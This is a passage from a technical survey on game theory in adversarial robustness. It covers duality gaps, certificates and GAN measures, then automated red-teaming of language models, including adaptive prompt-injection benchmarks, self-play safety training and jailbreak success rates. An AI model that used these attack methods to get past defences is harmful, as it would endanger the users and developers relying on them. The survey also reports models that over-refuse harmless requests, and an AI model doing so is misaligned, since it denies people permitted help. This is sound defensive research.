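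Subtracting a lower limit on the max-min value from an upper limit on the min-max value gives an upper limit on the gap. If only the attacker may randomise, the true gap in the filter game is 0.6 − 0.418 = 0.182, and the first two tests show that it is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Proving that a gap exists is harder, because the tester must show that every defence has a weakness.

### Lower limits from pairs of images

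*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an argument that applies to every two-class classifier. If two images from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where any classifier gets one wrong. The attacker therefore wants to form as many such pairs as possible without using any image twice.

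Suppose one class has images at 0, 3 and 6 on a line, the other has images at 1, 2 and 9, and the attacker can move each image by up to 1. The attacker can move 0 and 1 to the same point, and do the same with 2 and 3, but 6 is too far from every image in the other class. Any classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong, so it makes at least two mistakes on the six images, a risk of 1/3. A classifier that assigns everything between 5 and 7 to the first class and everything else to the second makes exactly two mistakes, so no attack can force more.

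The general formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. For two equally likely classes,

lowest adversarial risk = ½ (1 − D),

where D is the smallest share of images that must end up more than 2ε from their partner when every image in one class gets a partner in the other. In the example D is 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier always reaches this risk. With no restriction on the classifier, the formula therefore gives the min-max value itself, and the gap is zero, in line with Pydi and Jog's proof that such games have a pure equilibrium.

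In an earlier paper, *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the formula and applied it to classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs). The lowest possible risk stayed at zero even when the attacker could shift every pixel by 40/255 of its range, five times the usual limit. It was also zero when the attacker could move an image a straight-line distance of 3, compared with a common limit of 0.5 in robustness tests (the distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1). They report very similar results for other pairs of classes.

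A zero here means some classifier labels all the stored images correctly under attack. It might do so by comparing each input with a memorised list, in which case the zero would be little evidence of how well it labels new photographs. Pydi and Jog accept that the true distribution of images may not allow zero risk, and they calculate limits for images with random noise added. With very heavy noise, the limit for CIFAR-10 at distance 3 rises to 0.25.

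They conclude from this that no algorithm trained with such noise can have an error below 0.25, but the calculation is for classifying noisy images, and a network trained on them might do better on clean ones. Much of the 0.25 also comes from the noise, whose standard deviation is half the average distance between images of the two classes. Even without an attacker, the best classifier would confuse two images that far apart about 16% of the time once the noise is added.

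### Upper limits from certificates

An upper limit on the min-max value needs a defence with a proven worst case. Randomised smoothing, which labels an input by a vote over many noisy copies, provides one for attackers with a straight-line limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the correct label. Then no change smaller than

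σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share p of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the protected distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

When the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The correctly labelled region loses the most copies if it is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. In this worst case, the share of copies labelled correctly falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share. For r = 0.5 in the example, that is 61%, so the correct label still has a majority.

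The tester calculates the share of images that have the correct label and a protected distance of at least ε. One minus this share is an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's adversarial risk, and therefore on the min-max value of any game in which the defender may choose that classifier. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the tested images at distance 0.5, so the risk on the tested images is at most 51%. The limit applies to every attacker, including one who designs an attack after studying the classifier.

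Certificates are often pessimistic, partly because the tester must estimate p from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, so the certificate can't exceed about 3.8σ. An image without a certificate may still be safe from attack.

### Duality gap, poor training or too little data?

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) lists a network that correctly labels 95.51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 87.28% under AutoAttack when the attack can move each image a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. When each pixel can shift by up to 8/255, the networks it compares score between 27% and 64%, though stronger networks exist. The first network's error under attack is about 12.7%, while the transport calculation puts the lowest possible error on stored images at about zero.

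About 4.5 points of that error come from mistakes on unaltered images, and the other 8.2 come from images the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them.

If the defender could use any classifier, almost none of the 12.7 points would be a duality gap, because the transport results suggest that an ideal classifier would have a risk near zero whoever went first. A gap could exist only because the defender is limited to certain networks. It could be as large as about 12.7 points, if AutoAttack missed little, or as small as zero. The mixtures that Meunier and colleagues trained for the stricter per-pixel attack are more direct evidence, since a mixture can remove a gap that a single network can't. These mixtures gained just over one point, which suggests a small gap, although better mixtures may exist.

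The evidence for poor optimisation is stronger. Bhagoji and colleagues compared their limits with adversarially trained networks on the same images, so a lack of data can't explain the difference. The networks' losses were above the limit, and the difference grew with the attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging once the attacker could move images by more than 1.5, although Pydi and Jog calculated that a perfect classifier for those images exists at twice that distance. Bhagoji and colleagues think training failed because attacks push a large fraction of the images close to the decision boundary. The networks may also have been too small to represent the ideal classifier.

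*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) provides a clearer case. It studies a fast form of adversarial training that collapses in half of its runs. Every run has the same network, data and attacker, and therefore the same min-max value, so the difference between runs is entirely a failure of training. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided the collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

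Limited data can also raise adversarial risk. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the exact increase for two round clouds of data centred at μ and −μ. Suppose the data has 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, μ has a length of about 5, and the attacker can move an input by 2. A learner who knew μ would have an adversarial risk of about 0.001. Having to estimate μ from n examples makes the risk higher, even with the best possible method.

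| Labelled examples | Length of the estimated centre | Lowest expected adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 3.54 | 0.06 |
| 1,600 | 4.47 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0.001 |

The calculation assumes that each coordinate of μ was drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the learner knows this. The duality gap is zero in every row because there are two classes and the defender may use any classifier. A developer with 100 examples would still see a loss 40 points above the min-max value.

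Robey and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy on new photographs late in training, which also points to limited data. Most of the 12.7 points therefore probably come from data, training and the limits of the network, but no measurement here separates the causes exactly.

### The "duality gap" of a single pair

Researchers also use the term for a number that describes one pair of strategies instead of a whole game. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed it for generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator network produces imitations of real data and a discriminator network tries to tell them apart from the originals. With the generator in the defender's place, the gap of a pair (x, y) is

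largest loss against x, over all attacks − smallest loss against y, over all defences.

| Pair in the filter game | Largest loss | Smallest loss | Pair's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, attack a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Filter B, attack b | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both players toss an even coin | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The equilibrium mixtures | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0 |

Adding and subtracting the game's two values splits the pair's gap into three parts:

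(largest loss against x − min-max value) + (min-max value − max-min value) + (max-min value − smallest loss against y).

The number measured for a pair of strategies is the sum of the defender's exploitability, the game's duality gap and the attacker's exploitability. For the even coins, these are 0.082, 0 and 0.018, which add up to 0.1. A large number for one pair may therefore mean only that at least one player is playing badly.

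Grnarova and colleagues estimate the number by freezing each network in turn and training its opponent for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data for training the GAN, finding the two opponents and calculating the result. If either search stops before finding the strongest opponent, the estimate is too low. With the even coins, if the attacker found a loss of 0.48 instead of 0.5 and the defender found 0.42 instead of 0.4, the estimate would be 0.06 instead of 0.1.

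The estimated gap can even be zero when the true gap is large. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, note that a gradient search can't leave a point where the gradient is zero, whether or not that point is an equilibrium. Jin and colleagues' loss −x² + 5xy − y² has such a point at (0, 0), which is not a Nash equilibrium. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the estimated gap there is zero but the true gap is 1, because the defender could lower the loss to −1 by moving to x = 1. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a small random nudge before each search. If the nudge moves the defender to x = 0.01, the search then moves away from zero and reaches x = 1.

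The measure is still useful for following training. On simple artificial data, Grnarova and colleagues found that it went to zero when a GAN learned the right distribution and swung widely when training was unstable. When a generator trained on handwritten digits got stuck producing a single digit, the measure stayed flat above zero.

*Generative Minimization Networks* (Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues, 2021) trains both networks to reduce the pair's gap, estimated with ten steps of search on each side. This turns the contest into an ordinary minimisation problem, but it can't remove a gap in the game itself. In the filter game without mixing, the smallest gap any pair can reach is 0.4.

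### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The difference between a defence's loss under a fixed attack and its loss under an attack designed for it measures how much the attacker gains from knowing that defence. This differs from the game's gap because, in the max-min value, the defender can choose a new defence in reply to the attack. In the filter game, a defender who always uses A loses 0.1 to attack a and 0.8 to attack b. The difference of 0.7 is larger than the pure game's gap of 0.4, and it remains when both players may randomise and the game's gap is zero.

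The attacker's gain from moving second can be large for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences and found that most were far weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much an attacker learns from round to round. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a defending language model a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and gives an attacking model control of some of the text the defender reads. A program checks whether the defender's answer breaks a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the checker's verdicts. The defender has no memory of other rounds. Three models played both roles in all nine pairings, with five contests per pairing in each scenario, for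 a total of 945.

| Defender | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An attacker with 15 rounds has more attempts as well as more information, so Jain and colleagues ran a test to isolate the effect of the information. On three scenarios, they gave every attacker 15 attempts but let only some see what had happened in earlier attempts. Those who could see it won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. With so few contests, the true rate for attackers without that information could be almost 10%, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

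They also saved the messages from 62 successful contests and sent each sequence three more times to all three defenders. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the model the attacker had originally faced, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tested a new model only on stored attacks on other models could therefore measure a much lower success rate than an attacker who studied the new model would achieve. The failures against the original model probably occurred because language models don't always give the same answer to the same text.

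Every rate in the benchmark is a lower limit on how often an attacker could beat that defender, because success was still rising at round 15 and different attacking models found different weaknesses. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many contests. The rates also depend on what counts as a success. The main checks recorded 108 attacker wins in the 945 contests, but a broader search for forbidden text in the defenders' answers recorded 152.

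None of these rates is a lower limit on the min-max value, because a developer can change the defence. In a test on six scenarios, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust the main task over later text that contradicts it. The attacker, which could adapt to the new instructions, won 70 of 270 contests, down from 110. Its wins fell to zero in two scenarios, but in another, which required the defender to keep a secret, it won 18 of 45 contests with or without the added paragraph.

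Letting the defender remember earlier rounds also helped. In three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests against a defender with no memory and 31% against one that could see the whole exchange.

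## Which game does automated red-teaming train a model to play?

Developers pit an attacking language model against a defending one for training as well as testing. The defending model moves second within a conversation, but its developer moves first over the whole deployment by fixing the weights.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) treats deployment as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to an edit of a model's weights, and the attacker studies the edited model before attacking. The attacker tampers with the weights instead of writing prompts, but the order of moves is the same when someone attacks a chatbot with prompts.

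A result that holds for one order of moves may not hold for the other. Suppose training can produce two versions of a model. Version 1 replies safely to prompt 1 and harmfully to prompt 2, and version 2 does the reverse. A harmful reply has a loss of 1 and a safe one a loss of 0. For each prompt, one of the versions replies safely, so a developer who could pick the version after reading the prompt would have a loss of 0. But the developer has to release one version first, and an attacker who studies it sends the prompt it answers harmfully, for a loss of 1.

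### A proof that equilibrium means safety

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, called a seed, so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious, and the defender replies to the rewritten request. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

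The defender's loss is 1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and between −1 and 0 for a safe and useful reply. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the defender in equilibrium gives an unsafe reply to some prompt y₀.
2. The attacker could send y₀ every time and cause a loss of 1. An attacker in equilibrium does at least as well, so the expected loss is 1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would cut its loss to 0.
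4. The defender therefore gains by switching, so the pair was not in equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues write their objective as a max-min value, in which the attacker commits first. A developer who releases a model commits before the attacker does, and so needs the min-max value. The two values are equal if a Nash equilibrium exists, in which case the theorem covers both orders.

The theorem doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. One is easy to find if the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, but a network's replies all depend on the same weights. With only the two versions above, the duality gap is 1 and there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Adding a third version that refuses everything would close the gap, because it loses 0 on both prompts. Any finite network can learn to be safe by refusing everything, but being useful as well is much harder.

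Liu and colleagues therefore penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests, which undermines step 3. In an appendix they treat the penalty as a ban on such refusals and require that the attacker still be able to write harmless prompts. They say the theorem holds unchanged under these constraints. But the proof uses a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, and the constraints can rule out both. A repaired proof would need a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely, and the training was supposed to find out whether a network can do that.

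Step 2 requires an attacker that can produce any prompt. A trained attacker doesn't meet this requirement, because a penalty keeps its writing close to its starting model's and a bonus rewards it for preserving the seed's intent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover prompts that the attacker can't write.

"Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which in most of the experiments is a classifier called WildGuard. If the judge consistently classifies some kind of harmful reply as safe, a defender that gives such replies can be in equilibrium.

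Finally, the theorem assumes exact convergence, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve. Suppose training stops when neither player could gain more than ε by switching. The defender's loss is then at most ε, since refusing everything would reduce it to zero. The attacker can raise that loss by at most ε by switching prompts, so the loss on the worst prompt can be as high as 2ε. With ε = 0.05, the defender could reply harmfully to that prompt one time in ten and refuse the rest of the time.

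### What follows from reading the prompt first

Most of the guarantee holds without an equilibrium. If the defender can choose each reply separately, then by the response-function identity from earlier, its best policy is to give the best reply to every prompt, whatever the attacker's strategy. A refusal has a loss of 0, so the best reply never has a loss above 0 and is never unsafe.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) make a similar observation about their method, AdvGame, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They note that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt and doesn't depend on the attacker. However, their solution depends on the seed and on whether it was harmful, while the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful seed and a harmless one can lead to the same prompt, as with the student and the poisoner who asked the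 same chemistry question, the attacker's strategy matters because the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker turns each seed into that prompt.

The attacker's prompts also matter because training time and network size are limited. They determine where the defender improves, and improving its reply to one prompt can change its replies to others. This is a better reason than the equilibrium theorem to train the attacker and defender together, but only experiments can show whether it holds in practice.

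### Prompts that the attacker never sends

MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, requires the defender's best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This solution is called a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, where a subgame is the rest of a game after some moves, here everything that follows a particular prompt. A Nash equilibrium requires less, as an example with two prompts shows. The table gives the defender's loss.

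| | Refuse | Safe, useful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | None exists | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends prompt 1 and the defender always refuses it, but would answer prompt 2 usefully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would sometimes answer prompt 2 harmfully. The attacker prefers prompt 1, where the loss is 0, to prompt 2, where the expected loss is −0.2. The defender can't gain by changing its reply to a prompt it never receives.

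Liu and colleagues' proof does not cover this case because it treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. Wen and colleagues point out that when replies are random, the proof shows only that the average loss on each prompt is at most 0. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must give prompt 2 the useful answer every time. Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a safe fallback, every reply the defender might give in such an equilibrium is safe. This is because a random choice among replies is optimal only if each of those replies is optimal, and an optimal reply is at least as good as the fallback.

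This guarantee is stronger because it assumes a defender that already gives the best possible reply to every prompt. MAGIC trains its defender only on prompts that its attacker writes, so the training does not directly improve replies to prompts that the attacker has stopped sending.

The two kinds of equilibrium differ in the example because the best possible loss is 0 on one prompt and −1 on the other. In Self-RedTeam, the defender's maximum score for a reply is the same whether it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. If the defender handled any prompt less than perfectly, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. Ignoring the bonuses for format and for preserving the seed's intent, a Nash equilibrium in that game therefore already requires the best reply to every prompt. Self-RedTeam's defender reads the prompt before replying, just as MAGIC's does, although Wen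 and colleagues also describe Self-RedTeam's game as simultaneous.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model longer conversations and make the defender the leader in each round. The defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. MAGIC's basic game instead pairs each prompt with the reply that follows it. Han and Zhu's solution requires the defender to choose the reply that is best given the attacker's response to it, at every point in every possible conversation.

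This requirement matters when a reply is harmless in itself but helps the attacker later. Suppose the defender can either refuse prompt 2 or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. Refusing ends the conversation, while steering leads to a follow-up prompt that the model answers harmfully 30% of the time. A defender that scores only the current reply rates the two options equally, but one that looks ahead assigns them expected losses of 0 and 0.3. Looking ahead helps because real models make mistakes. A defender that always handled the follow-up safely would have no reason to avoid it. Han and Zhu's scoring gives the defender zero loss for both safe and blocked conversations, so a defender that blocks everything is also in equilibrium.

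Finding this equilibrium over all possible prompts is infeasible, so Han and Zhu use a local condition instead. When the current prompt is blocked or harmless, the average success of attacks near it must be at most ε. A low average gives little protection against an attacker who can try many prompts. If one nearby prompt in a hundred works, the average is only 0.01, but an attacker who tries all hundred will succeed.

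Their defence, the Purple Agent, doesn't train a model. It blocks any prompt close in meaning to one that has already worked, either in a real attack or in one that the defence simulated. On DeepSeek-V3, a guided search with 200 queries found an average of 79.0 successful attacks without the defence and 39.4 with it. With 100 queries, the defence cut the average from 46.4 to 17.7 on DeepSeek-V3 but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B. Han and Zhu don't report how many harmless prompts the Purple Agent blocks.

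### How the two sides take turns in training

Self-RedTeam plays a batch of games with the model's current weights and then updates both roles at once. AdvGame also updates both sides at each step, but uses separate attacker and defender models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model shared between the two roles makes a poor defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe.

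MAGIC alternates between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also alternates, after first training only the attacker. While the attacker trains, the defender's weights are fixed, as they would be after a release. But when the defender trains, it improves against the current attacker without accounting for how the attacker will respond to the new weights. Adversarial training of image classifiers makes the same simplification.

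*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the deployment order. Its attacker, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the defender reads during a task, such as emails or web pages. The attacker can test drafts on the current defender and revise them before submitting one, so within each game it searches after the defender's weights are fixed. The defender learns from the submitted attack, and the developers discard the drafts.

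The methods also differ on whether the two sides should have exactly opposite goals. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) scores each reply for safety from 1 to 5 and uses the score to give the two sides opposite rewards, which it says keeps training stable. Paulus and colleagues argue that opposite rewards let the attacker win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

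### What training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including one whose tendency to refuse had been removed beforehand. They also trained each model on its own ordinary answers to preserve its conversational quality. They tested the models on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes harmful requests disguised with tactics taken from real chatbot users and harmless requests written to look harmful. The table gives percentages.

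| Model | Harmful replies, before | Harmful replies, after | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 21.4 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1 | 24.0 | 99.2 | 80.6 |

Training made every model safer, but none came close to giving the safe reply to every prompt that the theorem guarantees. During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100%, so the failures on WildJailbreak come mostly from prompts unlike those its own attacker was sending. A Nash equilibrium constrains the defender's replies to such prompts the least, and training has the least effect on them.

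Attacks that adapt to the model also still worked. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt based on the target's replies, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after. A method that spreads its attack over several turns succeeded 66% of the time after training, down from 76%.

A model can also become safer by refusing more. In Self-RedTeam, both roles normally reason in private before they write. When Liu and colleagues removed this step and the training on ordinary answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 2.4% of the disguised harmful requests but answered only 52.8% of the harmless ones.

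AdvGame had a similar problem on Llama-3.1-8B, one of its two models. Harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful replies fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, and the model still answered 94.4% of the harmless requests.

MAGIC reduced harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.3% to 7.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, while the models answered 96.8% and 94.4% of the harmless requests. Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% harmful replies for Self-RedTeam on the 7B model, but the judge that scored this test was also used to train MAGIC. With GPT-4o as the judge and PAIR as the attack, on a different set of requests, the rates were 25.3% for MAGIC, 31.9% for Self-RedTeam and 44.4% for the original model. Part of MAGIC's lead on WildJailbreak may therefore come from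 fitting the judge used in its training.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

If the attacker's main job is to choose useful training prompts, a good fixed attacker might do almost as well as one that keeps learning. Each of the three methods has been compared with a version without a learning attacker. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B. The judges differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

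| Method | Learning attacker | No learning attacker | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9 | 56.6 | A fixed set of attacks |
| AdvGame | 8.5 | 16.6 | An attacker that learned only the required format |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 12.7 | An attacker trained beforehand, then frozen |

Training with a learning attacker instead of a frozen one led to fewer harmful replies in the first two methods but more in MAGIC. This may be because MAGIC's frozen attacker was already strong, having learned from examples of 20 rewriting strategies. But the learning attacker made MAGIC's defender less likely to refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. On XSTest, a set of such requests, the defender answered 94.5% after training with the learning attacker and 81.2% after training with the frozen one.

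Self-RedTeam's advantage is also narrower than the table suggests, because its seeds come from WildJailbreak too. On two other attack collections, the 7B model did slightly worse with self-play than with fixed attacks, at 16.1% against 15.9% on HarmBench and 22.2% against 21.4% on DAN. Without the extra training on ordinary answers, self-play was clearly better on both, at 7.6% against 13.2% on HarmBench and 5.8% against 12.4% on DAN. But without that training, both the self-play and fixed-attack models scored much lower than the original model on a test of general conversation.

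Wallace and colleagues varied both whether the attacker learned and what it could see. They trained a defender against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned throughout. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust to prompt injections held out from training. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against it fell below 4% in scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection contest.

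### Does a moving target keep attacks varied?

If a defender sees only one kind of attack, it may not learn to defend against others. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. They think this is because the defender in self-play learns to block whatever has been working, which forces the attacker to try something else.

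Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks can become less varied even when the defender learns. In three runs, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker received 24 updates and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, received 12. By the end, the attacks on the same request differed in meaning 61% to 63% as much as the untrained attacker's did. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

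In two of the runs, variety rose early on, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, before it fell. Researchers who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that training increases variety.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Tava compared several attacks on one request, while Liu and colleagues compared attacks on many different requests. An attacker that used a different tactic for each request, but always the same one for a given request, would look narrow in Tava's comparison and varied in Liu and colleagues'. Tava also rewarded the attacker only for success and had no run with a fixed defender, so the attacks might have narrowed even more without the defender's updates.

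Using several defenders may help more than updating one. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that trained with a single learning defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. An attacker can therefore learn varied attacks even if the defenders don't change during training, as long as they differ enough from one another.

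### Comparing the orders directly

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the order of updates. MAGIC alternates between updating the two roles and Self-RedTeam updates both at once, but they also differ in whether the roles share a model, how the attacker is initialized and which judge gives the rewards. AdvGame differs from both in its rewards and its learning algorithm. MAGIC's better results are therefore weak evidence for alternating updates.

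Cai and colleagues distinguish simultaneous self-play from leader–follower training, in which one side's updates take the other's response into account. Their leader–follower examples come from preference learning, where a language model may lead and the reward model that scores its answers may follow. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* compares a Follower trained against a learning Leader with one trained against a fixed Leader. The Follower trained against the learning Leader met all the instructions in 35.1% of test prompts, compared with 28.3% for the other, by the more lenient of two scoring rules. This result supports training against an opponent that learns, but the experiment doesn't compare leader–follower updates with simultaneous or alternating ones.

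*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) controls more conditions by giving the same attacker 24 updates in each of three set-ups: with a learning defender, with a frozen defender, and with a learning defender but smaller attacker updates. But freezing the defender also changes how often attacks succeed, and so how many the attacker can learn from. The comparison measures these effects together, so it can't show how much of any difference is due to the defender's ability to respond.

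## What does a defender gain by moving last?

Adversarial training and red-teaming change a model before its release. Other defences act after the attacker has chosen an attack. The defender may adapt its model to the inputs it receives, refuse suspicious ones, or repair a weakness after someone finds it.

Suppose harmful messages arrive in large batches, and the defender inspects each batch before choosing one filter to run on all of it. A batch that mixes attacks a and b causes the same average loss as an attacker who randomises in those proportions. The defender can therefore keep the average loss at or below 0.418 by running A when more than 6/11 of the messages use attack a, and B otherwise. Earlier, the defender could guarantee this only by choosing a filter at random and hiding the choice. The batch rule can be public, because an attacker who knows it still can't push the loss any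 higher.

A worse rule would be to run A whenever more than half of the batch uses attack a. The loss is 0.1 on batches made up entirely of a and 0.2 on batches made up entirely of b, so the rule would look excellent in tests on those batches. But an attacker who knows the rule can send just over half a and cause a loss of almost 0.45. The defender picks the filter last, but it committed to the rule R first, so its guarantee is still a min-max value:

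min over R of max over batches z of L(R(z), z).

The defender gains because it has more rules to choose from than filters.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

In the filter game the defender could tell the attacks apart, but inputs usually arrive without labels, so the defender has to rely on the inputs alone. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for classifiers with two possible answers.

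1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. A batch of n natural test inputs arrives from the same distribution.
3. The attacker replaces any number of them with inputs of its choice. It knows h, the training data, the correct labels and the learner's code.
4. The learner sees the altered batch without labels, and decides which inputs to answer with h and which to reject.

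This is a form of *transductive learning*, in which the learner sees the inputs it must label before answering. The attacker can replace inputs with anything, not just small changes to natural inputs. The main restriction is that the correct labels must follow some rule in a known class. The *VC dimension* d measures how flexible that class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane.

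The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree, then searches again, counting only disagreements on the inputs it still accepts. It stops when no classifier that agrees with h on the training data has such disagreements on more than a fraction ε of the test batch.

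For example, suppose the correct rule labels everything inside some interval positive. The training data has positives at 3 and 5 and negatives at 0 and 8, and h labels everything from 3 to 5 positive. The attacker puts 40 of the 100 test inputs at 6. The interval from 3 to 6 also fits the training data but disagrees with h on those 40 inputs, so Rejectron can use it to reject everything above 5 and up to 6. If the attacker had put only one input at 6 and ε were 5%, Rejectron would have answered it, adding at most one mistake in 100.

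The correct rule is itself one of the classifiers that Rejectron can compare with h. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch among the accepted inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. Errors therefore can't exceed ε. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, because every classifier it uses agrees with h on all of them. Natural test inputs come from the same distribution, so it rejects few of those either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of the original natural inputs that Rejectron would reject are both at most

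√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

whatever batch the attacker chooses. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.9%.

The learner needs to be able to abstain. If it has to answer, it can be wrong on every input the attacker places where the training data leaves two labels possible. Rejecting those inputs avoids the errors, but the theorem sets no fixed limit on how much of the attacked batch Rejectron rejects. An attacker who replaces 30% of the inputs may get all of those rejected, along with up to 5.9% more. This is a good result against a spammer, but a poor one if the attacker wants to shut the service down. According to *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), in later work Kalai and Kanade studied the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and other researchers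 let the learner reject the whole test set, in the hope of finding faster algorithms.

The method also needs large batches. For some classes, no learner can keep errors and false rejections below ε in total unless the training set and the batch each contain on the order of d/ε² examples. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 times an unknown constant. The method therefore suits a nightly review of uploaded images better than a chatbot that must answer each message immediately.

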